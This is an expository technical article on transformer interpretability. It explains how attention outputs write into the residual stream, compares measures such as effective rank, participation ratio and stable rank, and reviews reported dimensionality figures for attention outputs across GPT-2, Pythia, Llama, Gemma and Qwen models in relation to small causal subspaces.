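# Low-Rank Attention Outputs and the Size of Causal Subspaces in Transformers

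## Attention outputs, the residual stream and causal mediators

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are neural networks built from a stack of similar layers. Each layer revises a set of vectors, one for each piece of the text. A vector is a list of numbers, and a list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how these networks compute their answers, study which directions in that space the model uses and what it uses them for.

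The vectors that attention layers contribute are concentrated in fewer directions than the space has, though still in thousands of them. Researchers can also often change one specific piece of a model's behaviour by editing its vectors along only a handful of directions, sometimes just one. This raises the question of whether the first result explains the second.

### Tokens, width and the residual stream

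Before a transformer processes text, software splits it into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. The usual kind of model learns by predicting the next token, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains. The model looks up a starting vector, called the embedding, for each token. The number of coordinates in this vector is the model width, $d$, which stays the same in every layer. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion parameters, has $d = 4{,}096$. Google's smaller Gemma-2-2B has $d = 2{,}304$.

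The layers are of two kinds, which alternate. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) work on each token's vector separately. Neither kind replaces the vector. Each computes a new vector of the same width and adds it to the old one, and the running total is the residual stream. In the notation of *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), the update at layer $\ell$ for the token at position $t$ is

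$$r_t^{(\ell+1)} = r_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}_t^{(\ell)}.$$

This way of looking at a transformer comes from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Its appeal is that a sum comes apart again. In a model with attention layers and no MLPs, the stream at any layer is exactly the embedding plus everything that earlier attention layers added, a fact that *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) relies on; with MLPs in the model, their outputs join the list. After the last layer the model multiplies the stream by one more matrix, and the result is a score for every token in the vocabulary. (Real models also rescale the stream before each layer takes it in. That step leaves the sum itself alone.)

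### One attention layer, step by step

The stream vectors of $n$ tokens form the rows of an $n \times d$ matrix $X$. An attention layer has $H$ heads that run in parallel, each working in $d_{\text{head}} = d/H$ dimensions. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads per layer, so $d_{\text{head}} = 128$. The equations below follow *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025).

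Head $i$ begins by multiplying $X$ by three learned matrices, each with $d$ rows and $d_{\text{head}}$ columns:

$$Q_i = XW_i^Q, \qquad K_i = XW_i^K, \qquad V_i = XW_i^V.$$

Every token now has a query, a key and a value, each a vector of length $d_{\text{head}}$. The names come from databases, where a query that matches a key retrieves a value. Here the match is a matter of degree. The head takes the dot product of each token's query with each token's key and turns the scores into weights:

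$$A_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_iK_i^\top}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right).$$

The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score in a row and divides by the row's total, so the weights are positive and sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer. Without it, the dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and the softmax puts nearly all the weight on a single token. In a model that predicts the next token, a mask also sets the weights on later tokens to zero.

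The head then averages the values with these weights, $Z_i = A_iV_i$, which leaves each token with one vector of length $d_{\text{head}}$. The layer places the results of all heads side by side to form the concatenated head outputs $Z = [Z_1, \dots, Z_H]$, which are $d$ columns wide again. Last comes the output projection $W_O$, a learned matrix of $d$ rows and $d$ columns. Cutting it into horizontal strips $W_i^O$ of $d_{\text{head}}$ rows, one for each head, gives

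$$O = ZW_O = \sum_{i=1}^{H} Z_iW_i^O.$$

$O$ is the attention output, the quantity that the layer adds to the residual stream.

Each head in the sum on the right can write into at most $d_{\text{head}}$ dimensions of the stream. For any one token, $Z_i$ supplies 128 numbers (in Llama-3.1-8B), which the multiplication uses as weights on the 128 rows of the strip $W_i^O$. Those rows are fixed once training ends, so the head's contribution is always a mixture of the same 128 vectors. *Tending Towards Stability* (2024) makes the same point when it calls each head's write low-rank relative to the stream. The same limit applies to reading. *Tracr* (2023) combines a head's value and output matrices into one low-rank $d \times d$ matrix, which determines both what the head takes from one token and what it adds to another.

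Together, the heads can exceed this limit. Thirty-two heads with 128 dimensions each can span the stream's full width of 4,096 if their spaces do not overlap, so the matrix shapes don't force the attention output into a narrow part of the stream. If the output is narrow, the cause is the learned weights, the text, or both.

### Subspaces, projections and singular values

A subspace is the set of all points that can be reached by adding multiples of some fixed set of directions, and its dimension is the smallest number of directions needed. For example, a flat sheet tilted across a room would be a two-dimensional subspace of three-dimensional space if it extended without limit and contained the origin. A point on the sheet has three coordinates as measured from the walls and floor, but two numbers are enough to locate it on the sheet. A subspace that interests researchers need not line up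 with the individual coordinates of the residual stream, just as the sheet need not line up with the walls.

Projecting a point onto the sheet moves it to the nearest point there. Projecting onto a single line gives one number, the dot product with a unit vector along the line, which is what *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) means by the value of a linear feature. A vector perpendicular to the sheet projects to zero. This happens in real networks. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) points out that when weights read from directions perpendicular to the current activations, the product is zero and nothing later in the network changes.

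Given a cloud of points, singular value decomposition finds the directions along which the cloud extends, and how far. Take four tokens with the vectors (3, 3, 0), (−3, −3, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). The third coordinate is always zero, so the points lie on the floor of the room. On the floor they are far apart along one diagonal and close together along the other. The decomposition writes the matrix $A$ of these vectors as

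$$A = U\Sigma V^\top,$$

where the columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions of unit length, the diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds one singular value for each direction in descending order, and $U$ records where each token falls along each direction. One can check the singular values by hand: project the tokens onto a direction, square the results, add them and take the root. The first diagonal gives 6, the second gives 2 and the vertical gives 0. Two of the three are above zero, so the matrix has rank 2.

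If the points average to zero, as these do, the columns of $V$ are also the principal components of the data, and each singular value is proportional to the standard deviation along its direction. The first component here accounts for 36/40, or 90%, of the variance.

Wang and colleagues collect ten million vectors for each kind of activation. In a sample of that size from a real model, hardly any singular value is exactly zero, so a strict count of the rank tends to give the full width or close to it. The kinds of activation differ in how quickly their singular values fall off. Effective rank uses all the singular values to give a continuous count of the directions in use. For the four tokens above, it lies between one and two because the second diagonal contributes less than the first.

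### Causal mediators

All of this describes where activations lie. It leaves open whether they make any difference to what the model outputs. For that, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, borrow a framework from the statistics of cause and effect. They treat the model as a chain of causes from an input $x$ to an output $y$, and anything in between through which the input affects the output is a causal mediator. It may be a single coordinate (a "neuron"), an attention head, the whole output of a layer, or a subspace at any tilt. The usual measure of its importance is the indirect effect,

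$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2)).$$

Here $m$ is a measure of the output, such as the probability of a particular word, and $z_1$ is the value the mediator $z$ takes when the model runs normally on $x$. The $do$ means that the experimenter intervenes to set $z$ to another value, $z_2$, which may come from a run on a different input.

Activations that correlate with a behaviour may not cause it, so researchers need to intervene on them to find out. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of a model that refuses some requests. Suppose a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier, that accurately predicts refusal from the activations of one layer. This shows that refusal is decodable at that layer. But an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both these activations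 and the refusal by separate routes. The probe would then be just as accurate, even though the activations it reads played no part in the decision. The researcher can distinguish these possibilities by changing the activations and measuring the refusal rate. A successful intervention shows only that editing at this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not show that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the edit will work on new prompts.

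Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, ran into this gap with Qwen2.5-3B, an open model. They gave it short texts in which a cup is, for example, blue in reality and green in a painting. Probes recovered the real colour 96% of the time and the painted one 94% of the time, against 25% by chance. They then took the difference between the average activations for the two contexts and added it to the residual stream. This changed the model's choice of colour in 48% of cases, which was within the 16% to 58% range for 20 random directions of the same length. Distributed alignment search worked. This method trains a rotation of the activation space so that swapping a few of the rotated coordinates between two runs transfers the chosen variable. Swapping two learned dimensions switched the answer in 97% of held-out cases and swapping four switched it in all of them,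 compared with 58% for a random one-dimensional swap. On two other models, Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B, one learned dimension was enough, although Steele and colleagues ran those tests with a single random seed.

### Three meanings of "dimension"

A causal variable may need only one to four dimensions. By comparison, Wang and colleagues measured an effective rank of about 2,523 out of 4,096 for the attention output of a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The two figures come from different models and experiments, but the contrast in size is typical enough to raise the question of whether variables end up in small subspaces because attention layers write into a reduced part of the residual stream. One difficulty with this explanation is that 2,523 dimensions still leave room for several hundred four-dimensional subspaces.

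The word "dimension" refers to three quantities here, which is part of the trouble. One is the number of dimensions that a layer's outputs occupy, which effective rank estimates. Measuring it requires only observation, by running the model on a lot of text, collecting the output vectors and decomposing them.

Another is the mediator dimension, the smallest number of directions whose replacement transfers one variable from one run to another. It is specific to a variable and a task, and only interventions can establish it. Because it measures what is sufficient for the transfer, it doesn't show whether the model needs the subspace. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of how models represent whether an answer is correct, tests that separately by erasing the subspace.

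Not every variable yields a small subspace. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a search for the carry digit in four-digit arithmetic, in two checkpoints of a model, using a version of distributed alignment search that also learns the subspace's size. The search settled on about 2,100 dimensions, roughly half the model's width, but swapping them produced the right counterfactual answer in only 1.6% of held-out problems for one checkpoint and 12.5% for the other. Since the swap did not transfer the carry, 2,100 should not be read as the dimension of its mediator.

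The remaining quantity is the total number of dimensions that affect the model's output, for any variable. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, call a direction causally inert if a small change along it does not affect the output scores. They count the other directions by taking the effective rank of a layer's average sensitivity matrix. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, they estimate about 1,990 out of 2,304. The estimate is very uncertain, with one 95% interval running from 545 to 5,130 even though the true value cannot exceed the model's width of 2,304. They treat the figure as an order of magnitude, but even then it is far larger than four.

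In the room with the four tokens, the three can differ. The attention outputs lie on the floor, so they occupy two dimensions. Suppose that the wide diagonal carries one variable, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, and that later layers respond to movement along that diagonal and the vertical but not along the narrow diagonal. The variable then has one dimension and total influence has two, the same number as the outputs but in a different plane. The outputs vary along the narrow diagonal without any effect, while movement along the vertical would have an effect, but this layer never writes there. The layer can pass the plural variable on to the model's output only if the change that the variable makes lies in the plane of the attention outputs and is not perpendicular to the plane that later layers respond to.

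## How effective rank is measured

The four tokens in the previous section had singular values of 6, 2 and 0, which give an effective rank of 1.75. Other common measures put the dimension of the same four points at 1.38, 1.22 or 1.11. All four figures are correct, because each measure reduces the list of singular values to one number in a different way. In the larger example below, the results differ by a factor of five.

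### Entropy of the singular values

Effective rank comes from signal processing, where engineers sometimes need to adjust parameters until a matrix loses rank. Ordinary rank is a whole number, so an optimiser can't lower it by degrees. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a continuous replacement. They divide each singular value by the sum of all of them, treat the results as probabilities, compute the Shannon entropy and exponentiate it:

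$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad \mathrm{erank}(A) = e^{H}.$$

Entropy is highest when all the shares are equal. The exponential turns the entropy into a count, so a matrix with exactly $k$ nonzero singular values, all equal, has an effective rank of $k$. In general, the effective rank lies between 1, when only one singular value is nonzero, and the ordinary rank. Multiplying the matrix by a nonzero constant or rotating the space doesn't change the effective rank. Stretching only one coordinate usually does, so rescaling every coordinate to the same variance before measuring will usually give a different result.

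If the outputs of a layer of width 100 have ten singular values of 10 and ninety of 1, the values add up to 190. The ten large values make up 53% of that total and the ninety small ones 47%, which gives an entropy of 4.04 and an effective rank of about 57.

Researchers also use the same formula with squared singular values, which are proportional to the variance along each direction if the data average to zero. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) computes entropy this way. In the example, squaring raises the share of the ten large values to 92% and lowers the effective rank to about 16.

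The singular values of a covariance matrix are the squares of those of the centred data matrix, up to a constant, so the effective rank of the activations is 57 when computed from the data matrix and 16 when computed from the covariance matrix. The two versions are easy to confuse because both can be called "the effective rank of the activations". Wang and colleagues use the data matrix.

Roy and Vetterli also interpret the measure as the average number of coefficients that matter when approximating products of many independent random vectors. Their derivation assumes that the vectors' variances along the principal directions are proportional to $p_i$. The variances of activations are proportional to $\sigma_i^2$, so the interpretation fits the squared version. The unsquared version is still a sound measure of how evenly the singular values are spread, but its value is harder to interpret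 as a count.

### Participation ratio, stable rank and cut-offs

Several of the other measures belong to one family, as Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial for psychologists, explains. Write $q_i = \sigma_i^2 / \sum_j \sigma_j^2$ for the share of variance along direction $i$, and define

$$N_\alpha = \Big(\sum_i q_i^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

A higher $\alpha$ gives more weight to the largest shares. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, $N_\alpha$ becomes the squared version of effective rank. At $\alpha = 2$ it is the participation ratio, and as $\alpha$ goes to infinity it becomes the stable rank:

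$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}, \qquad \mathrm{srank}(A) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, proportional to $\sigma_i^2$, and $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value. In the example the participation ratio is about 12 and the stable rank 10.9.

For any spectrum, the unsquared effective rank is at least as large as the squared one, which is at least as large as the participation ratio. The stable rank is never larger than any of these. The gaps can be wide in real data. Del Giudice computed three measures from a single correlation matrix of 30 personality scores from 617,180 people and got 17.5 for the squared-type entropy measure, 10.8 for the participation ratio and 4.4 for the measure that corresponds to stable rank.

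The choice of measure depends on whether the small singular values are noise or carry information. Suppose the layer in the example writes in ten directions and the ninety values of 1 are noise. Without the noise, every measure would give 10. The noise raises the stable rank only to 10.9 but raises the effective rank to 57. Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026) choose stable rank for this robustness in *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training*. But if the ninety small directions carry information, the stable rank barely counts them. Del Giudice advises against stable rank for most purposes because, once the sum of the squared singular values is fixed, it depends only on the largest one.

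A low stable rank is also weak evidence that a few directions are enough to store the data. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1 has a stable rank of about 2, but its top direction captures only about half the variance, and covering 90% takes 81 directions.

Counting components up to a cut-off is simpler. One sorts the directions by variance and finds the smallest $k$ for which

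$$\frac{\sum_{i \le k} \sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2} \ge \tau,$$

with $\tau$ commonly set at 0.9 or 0.99. In the example, 90% of the variance needs 10 components and 99% needs 90. Nothing in the data picks out either threshold, which is a reason to report several, as *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) does with 50%, 70% and 90%. Wang and colleagues also report the share of singular values that exceed 1% of the largest. All hundred do in the example, so by that measure the layer uses its full width.

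The table lists these results. Its last column shows the effect of raising one of the ten large singular values from 10 to 200 while leaving the other ninety-nine values unchanged.

| Measure | Ten values of 10, ninety of 1 | One of the tens raised to 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, singular values | 56.6 | 13.5 |
| Effective rank, squared singular values | 15.9 | 1.2 |
| Participation ratio | 11.9 | 1.05 |
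| Stable rank | 10.9 | 1.02 |
| Components for 90% of variance | 10 | 1 |
| Components for 99% of variance | 90 | 7 |
| Values above 1% of the largest | 100 | 10 |

Since the width is 100, each entry is also a percentage of the width, and the percentages in the middle column run from 10 to 100 for the same cloud of points. Percentages from different measures therefore can't be compared. Ramasinghe and colleagues report that attention activations in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model have about 0.1% to 0.5% of the maximum possible rank, while Wang and colleagues put attention outputs at around 60%. These results do not conflict, because the lower figures are stable ranks and the higher one is an unsquared effective rank. The activations also differ, since Ramasinghe and colleagues use "attention outputs" to mean the queries, keys and values, which the layer computes before it mixes any tokens.

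The term "effective rank" can refer to different measures. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) uses it for the number of components needed to reach a variance threshold, which would be 10 or 90 in the example.

The points with an effective rank of 57 spread unevenly across all 100 dimensions, so effective rank is not the dimension of a subspace that contains them. Wang and colleagues describe attention outputs as confined to a low-dimensional subspace, but an effective rank cannot establish that. They report that nearly 75% of the singular values in the layer they examine most closely exceed the 1% cut-off. That is about 3,060 directions, some 500 more than the effective rank.

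### The fraction of loss recovered

All the measures so far describe the shape of the cloud. Wang and colleagues add one that involves running the model. Language-model loss is the average penalty for assigning low probability to the token that actually comes next. They measure it three times: with the model intact, with the layer's output set to zero, and with the output projected onto its top $k$ singular directions. Then

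$$\text{fraction recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_k}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

If the loss were 2.0 with the layer's output intact, 2.5 with the output set to zero and 2.05 with only the top $k$ directions kept, the fraction recovered would be 0.9. This fraction is relative to the increase in loss from zeroing the layer. When the rest of the model can largely make up for the missing layer, that increase is small, and even a low fraction recovered may correspond to a negligible increase in loss.

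Singular values don't determine this measure, so we can't work it out for the hundred-dimensional example. Later layers might use only the ten wide directions, in which case $k = 10$ recovers everything, or they might use mostly the narrow ones. Wang and colleagues needed 39% of the dimensions to recover 99% of the loss in the Llama-3.1-8B layer whose effective rank is about 62% of the width.

This test provides causal evidence because it is an intervention, but $k$ is not a count of the directions that matter. The procedure adds directions in order of variance, so an important low-variance direction enters late, and every useless direction added before it increases $k$. A different choice of directions might recover the same loss with fewer. The test also averages the loss over all predictions on ordinary text, so a direction that matters only for a rare task would hardly change the result.

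### Choices that move the number

Activations often have a large average that is the same for every token. Unless researchers subtract this average, which is called centring, it appears as one very large singular value and has much the same effect as the 200 in the table. For this reason, Chun, Canatar and colleagues define separate centred and uncentred participation ratios in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025). Wang and colleagues subtract the mean, so their effective rank describes how the outputs vary around it.

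**Outlier tokens.** In many models the first token of a text acquires an enormous residual stream vector, hundreds or thousands of times as long as the others. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove what this does to the spectrum. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of the rest. Then

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R,$$

where $\alpha$, here a number between 0 and 1, measures how well the other vectors line up with the first. Take a text of 1,000 tokens in which the first vector is 1,000 times as long as each of the others. $M$ is then about a thousand times $R$, and a single direction holds at least 99.9% of the total even if $\alpha$ is zero. Centring doesn't cure this, because the long vector remains far from the average.

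To check that these vectors were the cause, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues stopped the first MLP layer of Llama-3-8B from writing to the first token. The entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits in the layers where it normally falls to 0.02. One token therefore caused most of the near-collapse, so a low entropy in the unaltered model is weak evidence about the directions the other tokens use. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by discarding any vector whose length is more than five standard deviations from the mean.

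Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues build a matrix from one text at a time, with a row for each token, then compute its entropy and average over texts. Wang and colleagues pool ten million tokens from many documents into a single matrix. The within-text effective rank can't exceed the number of tokens in the text, however wide the model is, and it measures how varied the vectors are within one passage. The pooled figure reflects all the directions a layer uses across a corpus. If different documents use different directions, the pooled vectors can fill the space even when each document's vectors occupy a narrow part of it. The pooled figure is therefore the relevant one for determining whether attention layers write into a restricted part of the residual stream.

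**Sample size.** With too few rows, the largest singular values come out too large relative to the smallest, and the dimension looks lower than it is. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate law for the participation ratio. With $P$ inputs, $Q$ coordinates and a true value of $\gamma$, the plain estimate $\hat{\gamma}$ satisfies, on average,

$$\frac{1}{\hat{\gamma}} \approx \frac{1}{\gamma} + \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q}.$$

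Their test on a Llama 3 model used 483 sentences per language and 4,096 coordinates. The law implies that a true effective rank of 100 would be estimated at about 81 with this sample, and at about 32 with a tenth of the sentences. In the test, using a tenth of the sentences gave estimates that were far too low, but they rose and fell across layers in roughly the same pattern. A small sample may therefore be enough for comparing layers, but it is unreliable for reporting effective rank as a percentage of the width.

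Wang and colleagues used ten million rows for 4,096 columns. They repeated their measurement five times on fresh samples, and the effective rank varied with a standard deviation of only 0.4. Repetition alone would not expose a bias that all five samples share, but such a bias should be slight with more than two thousand rows per column. However, they point out that activations from the same document are often highly correlated, so the rows contain less independent data than their number suggests.

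**Noise and numerical precision.** Random error makes the dimension look higher, whereas a small sample makes it look lower. The error scatters points equally in all directions, which raises the smallest singular values. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) deals with both biases in the participation ratio by splitting the data into two halves and using the covariance between them, so that anything specific to one half tends to cancel.

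Rounding is one source of such error. Many models run in bfloat16, a compact number format in which neighbouring values differ by up to about 0.8%. Wang and colleagues cite this resolution alongside their 1% cut-off for singular values. The two are only roughly comparable, because rounding error is relative to the size of each coordinate, while the cut-off is relative to the largest singular value. A direction below the cut-off could still carry a real signal.

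Measured effective rank depends on the corpus, more so for some activations than for others. A model that reads only one kind of text may use only some of its directions. In the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, Wang and colleagues found that the residual stream had an effective rank of 2,000 on code from GitHub and 3,140 on a broad Chinese corpus. The effective rank of the attention output barely differed (2,410 and 2,356).

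### Intrinsic dimension

Every measure above is linear, meaning that it counts straight directions. Points on a circle need two such directions, but a single number, the angle, specifies a point's position on the circle, so the circle's intrinsic dimension is 1. A curve that winds through a hundred dimensions also has an intrinsic dimension of 1, even if its effective rank is close to 100.

The usual estimator, TwoNN, looks only at each point's two nearest neighbours. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the distances to them and $\mu = r_2/r_1$, then for points spread evenly over a surface of dimension $I$, the proportion of ratios below $\mu$ is

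$$F(\mu) = 1 - \mu^{-I}.$$

Along a line, half the points have a second-nearest neighbour at least twice as far away as the nearest. In ten dimensions, the median ratio of these two distances is only 1.07. The estimator fits the dimension $I$ to the observed ratios. It is sensitive to noise because it relies on such short distances, and Chun and colleagues found that it substantially overestimated a known dimension when they added noise.

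Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, measured linear and intrinsic dimension on the same activations. They ran Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and a range of Pythia models on sentences from an artificial grammar and on ordinary text, and kept the residual stream vector of each sequence's last token. Covering 99% of the variance took on the order of a thousand components, whereas TwoNN gave an intrinsic dimension on the order of ten. The number of components grew in proportion to the model's width, while the intrinsic dimension hardly changed. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that intrinsic dimension varied little with width, with the TwoNN estimate peaking at about 19 to 22 in six models with widths from 768 to 2,048.

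Lee and colleagues also tried the participation ratio and in some cases found it was lower than the intrinsic dimension. They considered this contradictory, since a surface can't have more dimensions than the flat space that contains it, and declined to interpret the result. Del Giudice's account resolves the contradiction, because the participation ratio measures how unevenly variance is spread, not the dimension of a space that contains the data. It can therefore be higher or lower than the intrinsic dimension.

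An intrinsic dimension of about twenty is not directly comparable to the one to four dimensions of a typical causal subspace, though it is much closer to them than an effective rank in the thousands. The swaps that locate causal subspaces replace linear directions, and values that lie on a curve can span more directions than their intrinsic dimension. For example, if a model stored the month of the year as a position on a circle, the variable would have an intrinsic dimension of 1, but an experimenter would have to swap two directions to transfer it from one run to another.

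## What has been measured across model families and sizes

*Attention Layers Add Into Low-Dimensional Residual Subspaces* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, August 2025) reported that attention outputs have a lower rank than MLP outputs and the residual stream. A revised version appeared at ICML in 2026 as *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*. Together, the two versions cover seven models from five families: GPT-2, Pythia (160m and 2.8b), Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, and Qwen3 (4B and 8B).

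Throughout, Wang and colleagues collect vectors from a given layer's attention output, its MLP output, and the residual stream after the layer has added both. The revised version uses ten million centred vectors per site, without the outliers. Most of the text comes from SlimPajama, an English corpus of web pages, code, scientific papers and other sources. Some comes from SlimPajama's GitHub portion alone, and some from CCI3-Data, a broad Chinese corpus.

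### The middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B

The effective rank of this layer's attention output is about 2,523, or 62% of the width, and 74.7% of the singular values exceed 1% of the largest. Across Wang and colleagues' five repetitions, no singular value had a standard deviation above 0.5% of its mean. Another table in the same paper lists the effective rank of the same layer as 2,506. The difference of 17 is about forty times the standard deviation across the five samples, so it probably reflects a difference in set-up rather than chance. It is only 0.4% of the width, but it suggests that the last digits of these figures are not reliable.

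The other two sites look very different:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values above 5% of the largest | 1,174 (29%) | 3,276 (80%) | 3,943 (96%) |
| Dimensions needed to recover 95% of the loss | 25.0% | 78.1% | 85.9% |
| Dimensions needed to recover 99% of the loss | 39.1% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

The first two rows come from the 2025 version, which used one million vectors, and the last from the revised version.

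The loss figures for the residual stream aren't directly comparable with those for the other two sites, because each percentage is relative to the damage done by setting that site to zero. Zeroing the residual stream erases everything the model has computed about the text so far, which should raise the loss by several units, so even one percent of that damage is a noticeable error. Zeroing a single attention layer's output does much less damage on average. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary, on this layer's attention output. Its reconstructions had an error of roughly a third of the variance, yet substituting them for the real output raised the loss by only about 0.008. Recovering 99% therefore allows a much smaller absolute increase in loss for the attention output than for the residual stream,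 and the attention output still needs far fewer dimensions to reach it. The MLP output is a fairer comparison because it is also the contribution of a single layer, and it needs more than twice as many dimensions as the attention output.

### Two different claims of 60%

Both versions of the paper give a headline figure of about 60%, but for different quantities. In the first, Wang and colleagues claimed that about 60% of the directions hold 99% of the variance in attention outputs, compared with more than 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In the revised version, Wang and colleagues claim an effective dimensionality of about 60% of the full space, which refers to effective rank. (They also changed their explanation, from the output projection to overlap between the heads.)

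The two measures can give different results. If a wide layer's singular values shrink by the same factor at every step and the last is 1% of the first, its effective rank is 56% of the width, but 99% of its variance lies in the first 50% of directions. A smooth decline can therefore produce an effective rank near 60% with no sharp cutoff between used and unused directions.

The spectrum in Llama-3.1-8B falls faster at first and then more slowly. If the two versions of the paper looked at the same layer, about 1,170 singular values exceed 5% of the largest and about 3,060 exceed 1%, so about 1,900 directions, nearly half the width, lie between the two cut-offs. Whether the attention output counts as confined to a subspace depends mostly on how these weak directions are treated. In the loss test, the top 39.1% of directions, about 1,600, recover 99% of the loss, which suggests that most of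 the weak directions contribute little to predictions on ordinary text.

### Five other models

Wang and colleagues report the effective rank at all three sites of the middle layer for five more models, as a percentage of each model's width.

| Model (width) | Text | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (768) | SlimPajama | 515 (67%) | 703 (92%) | 656 (85%) |
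| Pythia-160m (768) | SlimPajama | 434 (57%) | 594 (77%) | 662 (86%) |
| Pythia-2.8b (2,560) | SlimPajama | 1,670 (65%) | 2,252 (88%) | 2,327 (91%) |
| Qwen3-4B (2,560) | SlimPajama | 1,122 (44%) | 1,485 (58%) | 990 (39%) |
| Qwen3-8B (4,096) | SlimPajama, GitHub only | 2,410 (59%) | 3,495 (85%) | 2,000 (49%) |
| Qwen3-8B (4,096) | CCI3-Data (Chinese) | 2,356 (58%) | 3,558 (87%) | 3,140 (77%) |

"About 60%" is a fair summary of five of the six rows, but the full range is 44% to 67%. The comparison with MLP outputs is better supported. Attention outputs have about a quarter to a third less effective rank than MLP outputs from the same layer, with a ratio between 0.66 and 0.76 in every row. Qwen3-4B has by far the lowest share for attention but the highest ratio. Its MLP output and residual stream also have unusually low ranks, so whatever makes this model different affects more than its attention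 layers.

The comparison with the residual stream is less reliable. In two rows of the table, the residual stream has a lower effective rank than the attention output: 990 against 1,122 in Qwen3-4B, and 2,000 against 2,410 in Qwen3-8B on GitHub text. These rows contradict the first version of the paper, which described attention outputs as consistently the most low-rank of the three.

An attention output can have a higher effective rank than the residual stream that includes it, because effective rank measures how evenly the singular values are spread. Suppose a stream of width 100 has singular values of 50 along five directions and 1 along the other 95. An attention layer then adds an output with singular values of 1 along 60 directions, including those five, and 0 along the rest. The output has an effective rank of 60. If it is uncorrelated with the stream, the squared singular values add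 in each direction. The stream now varies along all 100 directions, but its effective rank is only about 24, because the five large singular values make up about two thirds of the sum of all the singular values.

A few directions with very high variance could explain both exceptions. Discarding unusually long vectors wouldn't remove such directions if ordinary tokens also vary strongly along them. The effective ranks alone can't confirm this explanation, but they do show that a low-rank residual stream doesn't imply a low-rank attention output, or vice versa.

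### Text, depth and size

In Qwen3-8B, the layer's attention and MLP outputs each change by about 2% between the Chinese corpus and GitHub code, while the residual stream, which accumulates outputs across layers, changes by more than a third. Wang and colleagues mention the residual streams of some narrow datasets, alongside attention outputs, as activations with pronounced low-rank structure. But the two corpora differ in language as well as breadth, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of narrow text, and it covers only one layer of one model.

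For depth, the paper has exact figures for three of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, counted from zero:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Attention output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 7 | 2,351 (57%) | 3,664 (89%) |
| Layer 15 | 2,506 (61%) | 3,611 (88%) |
| Layer 23 | 2,654 (65%) | 3,634 (89%) |

The attention output gains about 300 directions between layer 7 and layer 23, while the residual stream stays about the same size. Three points from one model can't establish a general trend, and they leave out the first and last few layers. They do show that two layers of the same model can differ by at least seven percentage points, almost as much as the two Pythia models differ from each other. Comparing a single layer from each of two models is therefore weak evidence about which model has the lower rank overall.

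In both families measured at two sizes, the larger model has the higher share. The share rises from 57% at 160 million parameters to 65% at 2.8 billion in Pythia, and from 44% at four billion to about 58% at eight billion in Qwen3. The Qwen3 measurements use different text, but the text made little difference to the attention output in the larger model. This pattern does not hold across families. GPT-2 is the smallest model in the table and has the highest share, ten points above Pythia-160m, which has the same width. With only two sizes in each of two families, one can't separate the effect of size from other differences between the models.

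The absolute difference between the width and the effective rank of the attention output grows with width, from 334 in Pythia-160m to about 1,570 in Llama-3.1-8B. But the effective rank also grows, from 434 to about 2,500. A larger model therefore has more directions available for carrying variables through attention, which makes it harder to attribute a causal subspace of one to four dimensions to having too few directions.

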